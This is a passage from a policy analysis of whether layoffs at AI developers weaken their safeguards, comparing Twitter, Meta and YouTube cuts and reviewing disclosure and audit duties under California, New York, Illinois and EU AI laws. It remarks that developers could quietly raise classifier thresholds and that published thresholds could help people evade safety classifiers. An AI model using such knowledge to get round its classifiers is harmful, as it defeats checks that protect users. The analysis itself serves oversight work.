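The prediction that maintenance and policy jobs will be cut first is fairly weak, because it rests mainly on Twitter's cuts. Meta seems to have protected its engineers in 2023, and in 2026 it automated much of its reviewers' work. An AI developer with good review software might do the same.

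The time between layoffs and rule changes also varied. Twitter dropped its COVID-19 rule within a month of its mass layoffs, and YouTube changed its election rule about five months after Alphabet announced job cuts. Meta's biggest changes came nearly two years after its second round of layoffs began, so they would have fallen outside the six-month limit.

AI developers' rules may be harder to monitor than social media platforms' rules because they are so short. Carozza and Nossel, who both sit on Meta's Oversight Board, found that Meta's policy for using its AI was just over three pages long, while its social media rules took up about 80. OpenAI's guidelines were just over 1,000 words. A developer could train its next model to allow more without editing such a short document, so outsiders should compare the old and new models' answers as well as the policies.

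Testing a model on a fixed set of requests avoids one problem with counting hateful posts, because the result doesn't depend on how many people try to misuse the model that month. The testers would have to keep the requests secret so the developer couldn't train the model on them. Even then, the company could object that the test doesn't resemble real use. Twitter could have made a similar objection to counts of hateful posts in December 2022, when its head of trust and safety, Ella Irwin, told Fortune (2022) that hate speech was down significantly when measured by views.

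The upper limit of 100% could easily be too low. Hateful posts on Twitter rose by about half, but violent content's share of Facebook views roughly tripled. Better labelling may explain part of the Facebook increase.

Platform workers report that the law has become the main reason companies repair safeguards. One told Platformer in *Trust and safety workers on why they're not speaking out* that companies now often ask only how little they can do without risking a penalty. But OpenAI and Anthropic tightened several safeguards in 2026 after incidents with their own models, without first being fined for them. Neither company had just made deep cuts, so this doesn't refute the prediction, but it suggests that an embarrassing incident can also prompt a repair.

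### What the law makes AI developers disclose

Outsiders can check published rules and test public models, but they can't see how many safety engineers a developer employs. The best staffing figures on Twitter exist only because Australia's eSafety Commissioner had the power to demand them. The new AI laws require much more disclosure than the rules platforms faced in 2022, but they focus on procedures rather than staffing.

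| Place | When the main duties begin | Who checks | Coverage of safety staffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Mostly the developer itself | Not a required topic |
| New York | January 2027 | Mostly the developer itself | Not a required topic, but the regulator can ask for more information |
| Illinois | January 2028 for frameworks and audits, January 2027 for some other duties | An independent auditor, every year | No specific duty in the published summaries, but auditors examine internal controls |
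| European Union | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | The developer and the European Commission | A voluntary code calls for appropriate resources |

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists ten topics for the framework, including protections against catastrophic risk, the use of outside assessors and internal governance, but the number of safety staff is not among them.

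The law requires developers to explain their "thresholds", meaning the levels at which a model's abilities become dangerous. Developers don't have to publish their classifiers' thresholds, so a company could raise one and let more dangerous requests through without changing its published framework.

California's rules could still expose some loosening. A large developer must publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about following it. A developer that promised to run a particular classifier and then secretly switched it off could break the law. But a developer can reduce that risk by writing a vague framework. A California State Assembly committee called the bill a "very light-touch approach".

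The law also covers only some of the harms platforms deal with. A catastrophic risk must involve the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Harassment and most scams fall well below that threshold, and the sexualised images made with Grok probably do too. New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition.

New York's framework requirements are similar to California's, although developers must describe their approach "in detail". They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says the final version left out the outside audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $3 million fine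 would be about 0.006% of Anthropic's reported annual revenue of $47 billion.

Illinois went further in July 2026 and became the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. Auditors must be competent in AI safety and have no financial interest in the developer, and their pay can't depend on the result, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. They must report on the developer's internal controls and on whether it substantially follows its framework. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. An auditor could reasonably ask whether enough engineers remain to run the controls, but no audit is due until 2028. An audit of compliance also won't reveal much if the framework commits the developer to little.

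Illinois also requires an anonymous channel for employees to report safety concerns, with quarterly reports to directors. That could help the board learn about staff losses before outsiders do. A national law might eventually replace some of these state rules, but Illinois will accept federal rules in place of its own only if they also include independent audits.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to manage serious risks. They can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice or by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The code's safety chapter was drafted on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would be covered. Signatories must write a safety framework, implement it and keep it up to date. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) also notes the importance of continuously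 checking that protections work. Such checks could reveal a classifier that has gradually worsened.

The Code comes closest to a staffing rule. Signatories are expected to give the people responsible for managing serious risks appropriate resources, including staff, but the Code sets no minimum headcount. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to request information from developers, demand access to their models and order recalls. It could request information about staffing, much as eSafety did, if it considered staffing relevant to whether a company was managing its risks.

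New York may have the simplest way to collect staffing figures regularly. Its financial regulator has broad power to make rules under the state's frontier AI law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Each large developer must file a disclosure statement with an office of that regulator. The law lists basic contents such as owners and contact details, but the text published by the New York State Senate also requires "all the information required by the office". If that wording allows questions about staffing, the office could ask how many safety engineers, policy staff and reviewers a company employs. It could also ask when the company last changed its classifier thresholds, though the office would have good reason to keep the exact thresholds confidential, because publishing them could help people evade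 the classifiers.

Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information in it changes materially. If the statement included headcounts, a developer would probably have to file a new one after a mass layoff of safety staff.
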